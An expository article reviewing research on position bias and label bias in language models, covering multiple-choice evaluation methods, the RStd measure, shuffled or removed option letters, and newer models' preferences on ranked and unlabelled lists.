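# Position Bias and Label Bias in Language Models: Multiple-Choice Questions, Rankings and Unlabelled Search Results

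## What label bias and position bias are

Large language models often have to choose from a list, such as the four answers to an exam question, a page of search results, the products in an online shop or the tools that a program can call. Each entry in the list is an *item*. A model's choice depends mainly on what the items say, but partly on their labels and positions, which should not matter. *Label bias*, which many papers call token bias, is a preference for certain labels, such as the letter A or the number 1, regardless of what the items say. *Position bias* is a preference for certain places in the list, such as the first or the last, regardless of what the items say or how they are labelled. Experimenters use the term *selection bias* when a model picks some options too often and they do not yet know which of the two biases is the cause.

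*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) traced most of the selection bias in multiple-choice tests to the letters and little of it to the order. The difference matters in practice because models now read many *unlabelled lists*, which have no letter or number beside any item. A search tool, for example, can return its results as an array in JSON, a plain text format for structured data. A model could not favour the letter A in such a list, but it could still favour the first or last item. The finding about letters also does not hold everywhere. On the legal questions in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), the bias was "positional first and token-dependent second".

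The problem has shrunk for benchmark scores but has not disappeared. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it is worst in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and nearly vanishes when a model reasons at length before answering. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the answer options on a law-school entrance test made no significant difference to any model's accuracy. Agents that choose on a user's behalf are a greater worry, because their choices often have no single right answer. Shopping agents in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) took the first-listed option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), the OpenAI models and DeepSeek chose the first of two neutral tool listings in 80 to 97% of trials, while Claude did so in only 21%.

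### How an evaluator reads an answer from a model

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* describes these as pieces of text that range from a single character to a whole word and average about four characters in English. OpenAI also notes that capitals and spaces can change the token, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can all be different tokens. Presumably, a letter A at the start of a line and a letter A after a space can be different tokens too.

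The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. LMU's course notes, *Introduction to Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ | w₁, w₂, … wₙ₋₁). The model answers a question in the same way, by continuing the text. In an example from Stanford lecture slides, the text is a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by an answer that begins with "Charles", and the most probable next token is "Darwin".

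Researchers running a multiple-choice test must also decide what counts as the model's choice. The simplest method is to end the prompt with "Answer:", look up the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, and take the most probable one. Zheng and colleagues did this with the open models in their study. For gpt-3.5-turbo, which returned text but no probabilities, they took the first token it generated.

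A bias of constant strength is most likely to change a model's answer when the options are close. Suppose the content of the options alone would lead a model to give B a probability of 0.40 and A a probability of 0.35. If label bias also makes the model favour the token A by a factor of 1.3, whatever text it labels, A's weight rises to 0.455 and A wins. If the content had favoured B by 0.90 to 0.05, B would still have won. The tool choices in *Advertising to Agents* fit this pattern, since order mattered most when the listings gave the agent no basis for choosing.

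A different method ignores letters and scores the text of each option. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, give the formula. For a prompt x and an option a that consists of the tokens a¹, a², a³ and so on, the score is

log P(a¹ | x) + log P(a² | x, a¹) + log P(a³ | x, a¹, a²) + …

Every extra token lowers this sum, so short options have an advantage. A one-token option with probability 0.2 beats a three-token option whose tokens each have probability 0.5, since 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 is only 0.125. Evaluators often divide the score by the option's length to correct for this. Another correction subtracts the option's log-probability without the question, which removes the advantage of common phrases.

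In *cloze scoring*, the prompt contains the question but not the options. The model scores each option separately, so their order cannot matter, as Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) note in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*. Qian and colleagues distinguish this from a hybrid format, in which the prompt lists the options, each after a dash, and the evaluator scores their full texts. The hybrid has no labels, but its options still have an order. People who speak of "removing the letters" may mean either format, but only cloze scoring rules out position bias by construction. However, it also prevents the model from comparing the options with one another.

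The scoring method can change the result substantially. Abbas and colleagues tested eight models with under two billion parameters, scoring the same questions both ways. One model, Llama-3.2-1B from 2024, answered "unknown" to 0.6% of a set of deliberately ambiguous questions under cloze scoring and to 47.8% when it had to pick a letter.

Both methods need access to probabilities, which companies often do not provide. For this reason, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) scores open models by the likelihood of each option and closed models by the text they write. *Global PIQA* (2025) instead divides models by training, using cloze scoring for those not trained to follow instructions and written answers for the rest. For a written answer, the model may have to give only a letter, or it may have to repeat the chosen option in full, in which case a program looks for the option that matches best.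 In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) told models to give only the letter, wrote a script that also accepted replies such as "Answer: A", and left out any model with more than 5% of replies that the script could not read.

Software that acts on a model's choice usually needs a more rigid format than prose, so the model often answers with an index, the number of the chosen item, inside a JSON reply. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) used such a format to study shopping agents. Their prompt lists eight products as a JSON array and requires a JSON object with three fields: the selected product's number, its exact title and a brief reason.

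### Labels in the prompt and labels in the reply

The three kinds of prompt that matter most for the question about unlabelled lists look like this when they deal with the same subject:

| | Lettered question | Numbered ranking prompt | JSON array of search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads | Which planet is the largest? A. Mars B. Jupiter C. Saturn D. Venus. Answer: | Rank these passages for the query "largest planet". 1: Mars has two small moons. 2: Jupiter is the largest planet. 3: Saturn comes second in size. | `[{"title": "Moons of Mars"}, {"title": "Jupiter, the largest planet"}, {"title": "Saturn"}]` |
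| The model replies | B | 2 > 3 > 1 | `{"selected_number": 2}` or `{"title": "Jupiter, the largest planet"}` |
| Label in the prompt | Letter | Number | None |
| Label in the reply | Letter | Number | A number in one version, none in the other |

The ranking prompt goes back to *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023). It gives every passage a number in square brackets and asks for the numbers in descending order of relevance, joined by "greater than" signs. *QReason* (2026) still uses this format, in nearly the same words.

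In the first two columns the labels in the prompt and in the reply are the same symbols. The JSON array shows that the two can come apart. A prompt without labels may still demand a label in return, and then the model has to produce a symbol that it has not read beside any item. It must in effect count to the second entry and write "2". The template of Allouah and colleagues works like this: it adds no numbers of its own to the array, but the reply has to contain one. So a model that is prone to write "1" has every opportunity to do so. (The template also asks for the product's title, which at least allows an evaluator to check whether number and title agree.)

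Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, varied the option labels and the form of the reply separately to measure how much each contributes. The options carried either letters or identical dashes, and the model had to reply with either a letter or the full text of an option, giving four combinations. Each question was a string of random words with four random options, one of which the experimenters had picked at random as the correct answer. Nobody can know the answer, so an unbiased model should score 25%. Each prompt also included five solved examples, and when the experimenters moved the correct answer to a given position, they moved it in the examples as well.

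When both the prompt and the reply used letters, some of the 13 open models consistently scored about 95% on this nonsense test. They had learned from the examples where the correct answer was. Replacing the letters in the prompt with dashes lowered the scores, but several models still did far better than chance when they had to reply with a letter. When they had to reply with the full text of the answer instead, six models averaged close to 25% with letters in the prompt, and eight did with dashes. The form of the reply therefore mattered more than the labels in the prompt.

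This is evidence about how readily models copy a pattern from worked examples, not about preferences they already had. A page of search results normally comes without worked examples. Still, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that an unlabelled prompt is enough when the reply has to name a label.

### Why an ordinary A to D question cannot separate the two biases

In a normal multiple-choice question, A is always the first option, B the second, C the third and D the fourth. A model biased towards the letter A will therefore give the same answers to every such question as a model biased towards the first position. Reordering the option texts doesn't separate the two biases. If Jupiter moves from B to D, its letter and position both change, and either could cause a change in the model's answer.

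Zheng and colleagues mention a case from early research on models as judges. When GPT-4 compared two replies to the same request, it tended to favour the one the prompt attributed to "Assistant 1". That reply also came first, so it was unclear whether the number or the position caused the preference.

The results of Abbas and colleagues on small models have the same ambiguity. They gave each model pairs of answers, one correct and one made up, labelled A and B. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% when the correct answer came first and 0.5% when it came second, because it chose the first option almost every time. Under cloze scoring it scored 47.6%. TinyLlama-1.1B favoured the second option, scoring 18.8% when the correct answer came first and 80.2% when it came second. (Both models date from before 2025 and are tiny by present standards.) Abbas and colleagues call this a position preference. But the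 first option was A in both orders, so a preference for the letter A would explain SmolLM2's scores just as well, and a preference for B would explain TinyLlama's.

Lelièvre and colleagues put the correct answer to each of 899 questions about teaching in each of the four positions in turn and found that some models tend to avoid option D. They acknowledge that their method "cannot separate token-level and positional bias".

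*PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a system of the same name that answers questions about research papers using the model claude-sonnet-5. On 50 multiple-choice questions, the system chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times, whereas an even spread would give each letter 12 or 13. Its accuracy of 84% had looked unremarkable, and only the letter counts suggested a bias. D was always the last option, so a bias toward the letter D and a bias toward the last position were, in Chauhan's words, "indistinguishable in a single ordering".

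D may also have often been the correct answer. Chauhan had no access to the answers and assumed that they were spread about evenly, but the later figures are evidence against this. Chauhan had the system answer each question under three arrangements of the options and take a majority vote, which raised its accuracy to 92%, or 46 correct answers out of 50. The system still chose D for 20 of the 50 questions. Only four of its choices were wrong, so D must have been the correct answer to at least 16 questions, which is more than a quarter. Part of the surplus of Ds therefore came from the questions. Zheng and colleagues had warned against simple counts because they mix up a model's preferences with an uneven answer key.

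The vote can weaken both biases but cannot show which one was at work. Chauhan moved the texts of the options but left the letters where they were, with D at the end in all three arrangements. To tell the biases apart, an experimenter has to separate letter from position, for instance by printing the labels in the order C, A, D, B. The same problem arises when a model answers an unlabelled list with a number. The first item is always number 1, so a tendency to write "1" produces the same answers as a tendency to choose the first result.

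## The experiments that traced the bias to option labels

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues ran the experiments that separated the effects of option letters from those of option positions, and they presented the results at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. All 20 models they tested are now obsolete, but researchers still use their conclusion. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that models express, cites it without qualification and calls option bias "token-level and model-specific". Anyone who designs a prompt on that basis is relying on a few measurements from 2023.

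### Earlier work on letters and order

Two other teams had already shown that reordering the options could change a model's answer. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, wanted to know why large models did worse on multiple-choice tests than their general ability suggested. Most evaluators at the time used cloze scoring, in which the prompt never listed the options together. Robinson and colleagues proposed listing all the options with letters and having the model answer with a letter. This works only if the model can link each letter to the option beside it, an ability they called *symbol binding*.

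GPT-3, from 2020, was poor at matching option labels to their contents. One question asked what kind of plant greenhouses are great for. GPT-3 answered A when A was pizza, and it still answered A after the experimenters reversed the list so that A was French beans.

To measure symbol binding, Robinson and colleagues gave a model the same question with its options in every possible order and recorded which option text it chose each time. Their score is the share of orders in which the model chose its most frequent answer. A question with four options has 24 orders, so a model that picks the same text in 18 of them scores 75%, whether or not that text is correct. A model that always answers A picks each text in six orders and scores 25%, the lowest possible result. On 100 science questions, Codex (a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on computer code) and the largest InstructGPT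 model were far more consistent than GPT-3, while GPT-2 scored close to 25%.

Models that could bind letters to options also scored higher when they saw the letters. On the full set of 500 science questions, Codex scored 83.0% with lettered options and at most 65.6% with cloze scoring, while GPT-3 scored 41.4% with the letters and 57.4% without them. Weak binding remained a popular explanation for selection bias. In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that the bias survived fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, but that training the models on the text of the options as well as the letters could reduce it.

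The consistency score shows that something other than content determines the answer, but not what, because the letters stayed in alphabetical order.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, attributed the bias to position. They used the correct answers to search for the orders that helped or hurt a model most. On a set of common-sense questions, GPT-4 scored 84.3% in the original order, 71.7% in the worst orders and 94.6% in the best. InstructGPT's score on a set of logic puzzles ranged from about 25% to almost 99%. Because the search selected for extremes, these ranges would also include answers that change erratically, without any steady preference for one position.

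They argued that order matters when a model is uncertain which of two or three options is correct, because a preference for certain positions then decides the answer. They had good evidence of the uncertainty. When they asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models said yes for over 94% of the questions on which order had changed the answer. Their evidence for a position preference was weaker. They deleted all but the two or three options the model had ranked highest, kept those in their original order, and found that accuracy hardly changed. They took this as a sign of position bias, but their prompts told the model to choose from A, B, C and so on, so a preference for certain letters could also have decided the answer. Zheng and colleagues objected that nobody had yet tested the effects of letters and positions separately.

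### The answer-moving test and RStd

Zheng and colleagues tested open models from the Llama, Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. The questions came from three benchmarks: MMLU, which covers 57 school, university and professional subjects; ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions; and CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question rather than the four in the other two. In most runs the prompt contained no worked examples, because examples can introduce their own bias.

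They first placed the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, and so on, and measured accuracy each time. This is the *answer-moving test*. An unbiased model would score about the same in every column of this table, which gives the results for four of their models:

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
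| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| llama-2-70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

The *position gap*, the difference between a model's highest and lowest scores across answer positions, is 27 percentage points for llama-30B. When all the correct answers are at A, llama-30B outscores gpt-3.5-turbo, though it trails by 14 points in the original order. The direction of the bias also varies, with llama-30B scoring highest when the answer is A and falcon-inst-40B when it is D.

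Evaluators still use the test. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* describes the same procedure, with options typically labelled "(A)" to "(D)". Despite its name, a position gap on a lettered test can come from position bias or label bias.

To summarise the unevenness in one number, Zheng and colleagues took the questions whose correct answer is A and calculated the share that the model answered correctly, then did the same for B, C and D. These shares are called recalls, and their standard deviation is *RStd*. A model with four equal recalls would have an RStd of 0. In the table, llama-30B's four scores average 53.4 and differ from this average by 14.8, 0.7, −3.3 and −12.2 points. The squares of these differences average 94.8, and the square root of that is 9.7. The published RStd for llama-30B is slightly lower, at 8.5, because Zheng and colleagues calculated it from the original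 order, in which each letter has its own set of questions.

That choice saves three-quarters of the runs, but it also means that RStd is never exactly zero in practice. The questions with answer A may happen to be a little easier than those with answer D, and chance adds some unevenness when there are few questions. RStd also doesn't show which label a model favours, so a model that favours A and one that favours D can have the same value.

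A given model tended to favour the same letters on every benchmark. For example, llama-30B preferred A and B, while gpt-3.5-turbo preferred C and B. But models of different sizes from the same family often favoured different letters, even though they were trained on the same text. If the bias only reflected how often each letter appears as an answer in the training data, models in the same family should have favoured the same letters. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the bias came from a combination of training data, model size and other training choices.

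### Shuffling the letters and removing them

Zheng and colleagues then changed the prompt in two ways. In the first experiment, they kept the letters but printed them in a random order, such as B, D, A, C. The model still had to reply with a letter. In the second, they removed the letters, listed the option texts one per line, and had the model choose a text.

Shuffling the letters means that a letter no longer always marks the same position. If a model prefers the first option, that option is now sometimes A and sometimes C, so over many questions the preference helps all the letters equally, and the RStd across letters should drop towards zero. If the model prefers the letter C, it will favour C wherever it appears in the list, and RStd should not change.

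Another way to test this idea is to remove the letters but keep the options in the same order. A preference for the first or last place can still affect the answer, but a preference for a letter cannot. Any bias that disappears should therefore be label bias, and any that remains should be position bias.

The results for gpt-3.5-turbo looked decisive. The table also includes the other changes that Zheng and colleagues tried on this model:

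| Prompt | RStd, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU | RStd, ARC | Accuracy, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, A to D | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |
| Lower-case letters | 6.8 | 67.0% | 2.1 | 83.1% |
| Numbers 1 to 4 | 3.8 | 65.8% | 2.1 | 82.3% |
| Letters in brackets | 8.1 | 66.5% | 4.0 | 82.4% |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 6.1 | 66.3% | 3.9 | 84.2% |
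| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.5 | 66.8% | 3.4 | 84.5% |

Shuffling the letters barely changed RStd, while removing them nearly eliminated it. Zheng and colleagues concluded from these results that label bias was a primary cause of selection bias. They also reported position bias, but it was irregular and depended on the model and the task.

Simple remedies did little. Telling the model that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly raised RStd slightly. Asking for reasoning before the answer lowered it by one point on MMLU and left it unchanged on ARC, but that was a 2023 model writing a short chain of thought, and recent models that reason at length behave differently. Labelling the options with numbers instead of letters reduced the bias somewhat on both benchmarks but lowered accuracy by one or two points. Zheng and colleagues then developed a statistical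 correction, PriDe, which estimates a model's preference for each letter and divides it out. It mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, which agrees with the part of Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's explanation that concerned uncertainty.

The shuffling result is solid evidence that gpt-3.5-turbo had a label bias, but it is less informative about position. Once each letter appears equally often in each place, a preference for the first place does not affect the RStd across letters, so the 5.1 measures label bias alone. The small drop from 5.5 also understates what position may have contributed. If the two preferences are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add, and a position effect of about 2.1 is enough to raise 5.1 to 5.5. The letters would still be by far the larger influence. Shuffling also produced unusual lists, lettered B, D, A, C for example,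 which lowered accuracy by over three points, and a confusing format may strengthen the model's preferences.

### What else changed when the letters went

Removing the letters gave the more striking result, but it also meant the evaluators had to find another way to read the answer. They had gpt-3.5-turbo write out the full option and compared that text with the correct option. For the open models, they calculated the likelihood of each option's text, divided it by the text's length, and took the option with the highest score. Either the missing letters or the new way of reading answers could have lowered RStd.

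Likelihood scoring in particular can make a bias look smaller than it is. If an option wins mainly because its wording is natural, the winners will be scattered over all the positions, and RStd will fall even though the model has become no better at ignoring order. Accuracy should then fall as well, and for several open models it did. These are the MMLU results for some of them:

| Model | RStd with letters | RStd without letters | Accuracy with letters | Accuracy without letters |
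|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-13B | 17.4 | 2.6 | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| vicuna-v1.3-13B | 10.5 | 2.0 | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| llama-30B | 8.5 | 7.0 | 53.1% | 49.3% |
| falcon-40B | 6.7 | 6.1 | 51.8% | 44.2% |
| llama-2-70B | 4.1 | 4.9 | 64.0% | 58.9% |
| llama-2-13B | 7.5 | 9.6 | 50.8% | 44.7% |

The large drop for llama-13B is hard to interpret, because without letters the model did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The drops for vicuna-v1.3-13B and gpt-3.5-turbo are more convincing, since their accuracy hardly changed.

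Across all 20 models, removing the letters lowered RStd by an average of 6.4 points on MMLU, 5.1 on ARC and 6.2 on CommonsenseQA. But some models, such as falcon-40B, kept nearly all of their bias, and in others it grew. Zheng and colleagues wrote that the bias of the two larger Llama 2 models "slightly increases" on MMLU and ARC, though for llama-2-13B on ARC, RStd went from 6.0 to 11.5. Zheng and colleagues suggested that label bias and position bias had been counteracting each other in these models, so removing one exposed the other. If so, a low RStd on a lettered test does not guarantee a low one on a list without letters.

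Zheng and colleagues advised against removing the option letters to correct the bias because doing so usually reduced accuracy. That was true when the prompt had no examples, but with five worked examples, average accuracy was higher without letters on all three benchmarks, by 1.2, 1.6 and 4.0 points. The loss seems to have occurred because the models had no example of the expected answer format, rather than because they needed letters.

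Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) provide a way to separate the two changes, although this was not their purpose. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, they scored 11 models from 2023 in several ways to study how small details of a test can rearrange a ranking of models. One method kept the letters in the prompt but compared the likelihoods of the option texts, so only the way of reading the answer changed.

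On MMLU, the new way of reading the answer lowered RStd for nine of the 11 models, and the average fell from 7.7 to 3.7. Llama-2-7b-chat's RStd fell from 16.1 to 3.5 with every letter still in place. A large part of the drop that Zheng and colleagues saw among the open models could therefore have come from this change. The result is consistent with label bias, but suggests that the bias arises mainly when the model has to produce a letter, and less when it only reads one, as Nowak and colleagues also found with their nonsense questions. Accuracy also fell by 12 points on average, so some of the improvement may only reflect cruder choices. On ARC, the same change lowered RStd for four models, raised it for six and left one unchanged.

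Alzahrani and colleagues also ran a cloze test, in which the models never saw the list of options. Neither bias can affect this test, so it shows how uneven the scores are without them. On MMLU, RStd was between 1.0 and 1.9 for ten of the models and 3.8 for the eleventh. By this standard, the 1.0 for gpt-3.5-turbo without letters shows no noticeable position bias. The 7.0 for llama-30B and the 9.6 for llama-2-13B are well above the cloze values, and a preference for letters cannot explain them because those models were also tested without letters.

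### Shuffles with other models and rarer symbols

Alzahrani and colleagues also disputed the shuffling experiment, calling it "inconclusive" as evidence against position bias. They repeated it on MMLU with the models in their own study, moving each option together with its letter, so that the list might begin with C. Zheng and colleagues' reasoning implied that RStd should stay roughly the same, but it rose for five models and fell for six. Llama-2-7b went from 8.5 to 23.7, and Llama-2-70b-chat from 11.0 to 1.9.

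The objection is strong. If a drop in RStd after shuffling indicates position bias, then Llama-2-70b-chat had a great deal of it, and so did Llama-2-13b-chat, whose RStd fell from 12.8 to 5.2. For Llama-2-7b, shuffling seems to have increased the bias toward certain letters. Zheng and colleagues' finding for gpt-3.5-turbo was one pattern among several.

Even for a single model, the pattern depends on details of the prompt. Both teams tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on MMLU, moving the correct answers to each of the four positions in turn. Zheng and colleagues found that the model did best when the answer was B, with a position gap of 7 points, while Alzahrani and colleagues found that it did best when the answer was C, with a gap of 13 points.

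Alzahrani and colleagues then tried to isolate label bias by replacing A to D with symbols that have no natural order and seldom occur in text: œ, §, ü and the Cyrillic letter Ze. RStd rose for all 11 models on MMLU, though negligibly for Llama-2-70b, and accuracy fell for all of them. The RStd of phi-2, a small model, rose from 4.0 to 39.1. If models favoured A only because it is familiar, rare symbols should have lowered RStd. Symbol binding is a plausible explanation for the increase. A model that has rarely seen § used as a label may fail to connect it with the option beside it, which would give a preference for a symbol or position more influence. The symbols also differed from one another in ways that might affect a model's answers. Nowak and colleagues later found that giving every option the same label made results more stable than giving each a different one.

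With the rare symbols in place, Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled either the symbols or the option texts. The changes again went in both directions. When they shuffled only the symbols, RStd fell from 29.5 to 15.8 for Llama-2-70b-chat, stayed at 22.8 for Yi-6B and rose from 25.8 to 28.6 for Llama-2-7b. They concluded that bias changes unpredictably and acknowledged that they could not tell how much each cause contributed.

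Some of this unpredictability is probably noise. They ran these last shuffles on three subjects whose questions they had checked by hand, to exclude options such as "all of the above" that stop making sense when they move. That left roughly 300 questions, or 75 for each symbol. At an accuracy of 35%, a recall based on 75 questions has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so an unbiased model would show an RStd of around that size by chance. Their own figures show the effect. With ordinary letters, Mistral-7B had an RStd of 4.1 on the whole of MMLU and 9.2 on the three subjects. A change of two or three points on this subset is therefore not evidence of a change in bias. The larger swings, and the shuffle on the full benchmark, are harder to attribute to noise.

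*Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) used a simpler comparison, reversing the labels for models that answer questions about images. LLaVA-v1.5-13B favoured A whether the letters ran from A to D or from D to A, and favoured 1 in both orders when the labels were numbers, which is consistent with label bias. Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed both label bias and position bias in every format.

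### Survey questions labelled A and I

Exam questions have correct answers, which limits how much a bias can affect a model's choices. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions with no correct answer, to see whose answers the models' responses resembled. The questions came from the American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau survey, and covered matters such as the respondent's sex, health insurance and employment. In most cases the models' choices depended more on how the options were arranged than on their content.

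Their measure of *A-bias* is the probability that a model chooses A, averaged over different orders of the option texts, minus the probability expected without bias. With two options the expected probability is 0.5, so a model that chooses A 80% of the time has an A-bias of 0.3. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in those with no more than a few billion parameters. *GYROval* cites this result as a preference for A that persists when the order is random. In the main experiment, however, only the option texts changed places and the label A always came first, so the preference could equally have been for the first option.

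An appendix to the study addresses this problem and contains some of the best early evidence on the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues randomised the order of the options and their letters independently. The question about sex, for example, had four versions, because either answer could come first and either could carry the letter A. They gave each model 3,000 random arrangements of every question, then calculated how often it chose each letter and how often it chose each position. This avoids the main weakness of the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, because the model always replies with a letter and both biases are measured from the same data.

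Position bias and label bias were both statistically significant for most questions. Label bias affected more questions, and the preference for A tended to be stronger than the preference for the first option, particularly in small models. Both biases declined in larger models, position bias more steeply. Zheng and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds up in a cleaner experiment, at least for the models tested, which were GPT-2, GPT Neo, MPT, Pythia and LLaMA. All of these date from 2023 or earlier, and none was trained to follow instructions.

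Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that models favour A because "A" often begins an English sentence. "I" does so even more often, so they replaced the label B with I and ran the experiment again. The small models now preferred I to A. This is unusually direct evidence for label bias, because neither the options nor their positions can explain why the preference moved to the new letter. It also supports the idea that a letter's frequency in ordinary text plays a part. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, though, given the results with rare symbols and Zheng and colleagues' finding that larger models with the same training data had different favourites.

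In the last experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues labelled the options with letters that are about equally common in written English, starting with R, S and N. Label bias became somewhat less common, but position bias became much more common, and this time large models had it too. They concluded that when no label gives the model a strong signal, it relies more on the order of the options.

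This may be the most important early result for unlabelled lists. The survey experiment suggests that the two biases compete, so that a strong preference for A can hide a preference for the first place until the letters have less influence. A list without letters may therefore have more than the small position bias that remained on lettered tests. The Llama 2 models whose bias grew when Zheng and colleagues removed the letters fit this account. Neither result proves it. R, S and N are still labels, and survey questions leave far more room for bias than questions with a correct answer.

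*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found a similar shift when newer models write multiple-choice questions and decide where to put the correct answer. When the options had letters, Llama models most often put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C, while almost all underused D. When the options had no letters, the models put the correct answer first significantly more often.

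## Whether newer models follow the label or the position

In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, newer models still preferred certain positions in the list after researchers changed or removed the labels. Zheng and colleagues' 2023 finding that letters cause most of the bias therefore does not hold as a general rule for these models. Removing the labels often made answers more consistent, but mostly when the models also no longer had to reply with a letter. The evidence is limited because most of these experiments used small models, images or unusual questions.

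### New labels for a judges' exam

The most direct test on a recent model comes from research into a different problem. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Volodymyr Ovcharov tested how often a model can answer a legal question without seeing it. The models saw only the four options, in Ukrainian, for questions from a public exam for candidates to Ukraine's appellate courts, and had to guess which was correct. With the question hidden, a model has little information, so a preference for a letter or position has more influence on its choice.

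For 400 of these questions, Ovcharov labelled the options in three ways: with the Latin letters A to D, with the first four letters of the Ukrainian alphabet, and with the numbers 1 to 4. The options stayed in the same order. If a model avoided the first option because of the token A, a different token should have changed how often it chose that option. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose as follows:

| Labels | First option | Two middle options together | Last option |
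|---|---|---|---|
| Latin letters | 9.2% | 49.3% | 41.5% |
| Cyrillic letters | 9.8% | 42.5% | 47.7% |
| Numbers | 9.0% | 60.0% | 31.0% |

Sonnet avoided the first option just as strongly whichever label it had, which points to position bias. But it chose the last option almost 17 percentage points less often with numbers than with Cyrillic letters, a difference that chance can hardly explain over 400 questions. Sonnet therefore seems to have had a position bias that certain labels strengthened or weakened at the end of the list. Amazon's Nova Pro, a 2024 model, chose the first option 18.0%, 14.7% and 18.2% of the time under the three sets of labels, and those differences are small enough to be chance. GPT-5.6 was also tested, but it had almost no preference that new labels could have shifted.

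The shares in the table come from blind guesses. When Sonnet could see the questions, it scored 73.8% with Latin letters, 75.0% with Cyrillic letters and 76.5% with numbers, so changing the labels made little difference to its accuracy. A preference that decides a blind guess may rarely matter when the model knows the answer.

The same results could also come from a model that avoids whichever symbol begins a series, rather than the first position. The Latin A, the Cyrillic А and the number 1 are different tokens, but each is the first symbol in its series, and all three sets of labels ran in their usual order. Ruling this out would require labels printed out of order, as in Zheng and colleagues' shuffling experiment, or labels that have no order.

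Ovcharov also counted the letters that 19 models chose on 8,128 questions from the exam, again with the questions hidden. These were the questions that remained after the removal of those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often guess from the options. The table gives the results for some of the models:

| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29% | 25% | 24% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 | 24% | 27% | 27% | 22% |
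| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% | 26% | 26% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 32% | 29% | 26% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12% | 24% | 29% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 20% | 30% | 42% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5% | 21% | 31% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2% | 59% | 29% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 92% | 0% | 7% | 1% |

The letters were in alphabetical order, so these shares cannot separate label bias from position bias, but they do show how much models differ. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose B more than half the time, while Mistral Large 3 preferred D. Even the two OpenAI models with similar names differed from each other.

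GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may have spread their choices evenly partly because they answered many questions correctly (51.5% and 49.3%). This does not explain the result for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which was right only 26.7% of the time and still used all four letters about equally, so a model can evidently guess without strongly preferring any option.

Fourteen of the 19 models chose A less than 20% of the time, although it was the correct answer to 29% of the questions. This reverses the older pattern. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a preference for A in all 43 of their models from 2023 and earlier. They suggested that models favour A because it is so common in English text, but that cannot explain why some models avoid it. In Chauhan's test, claude-sonnet-5 often chose D, which resembles Sonnet 4.6's preference for the last option, though the test had only 50 questions.

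### Reversed letters and codes without an order

In *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas showed models photographs of birds, dogs, cars and other subjects, each with four descriptions labelled from A to D or from D to A. LLaVA-v1.5-13B, a 2023 model, favoured A whether it came first or last, and more strongly when the questions were harder. It used the letters evenly when the wrong descriptions were about unrelated things, but when they were about very similar birds, it chose A nearly three times as often as A was correct.

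On the hardest bird questions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 2025, did not consistently favour one letter or one position. It favoured C, the third option, when the labels ran from A to D, but D, the first option, when they ran from D to A.

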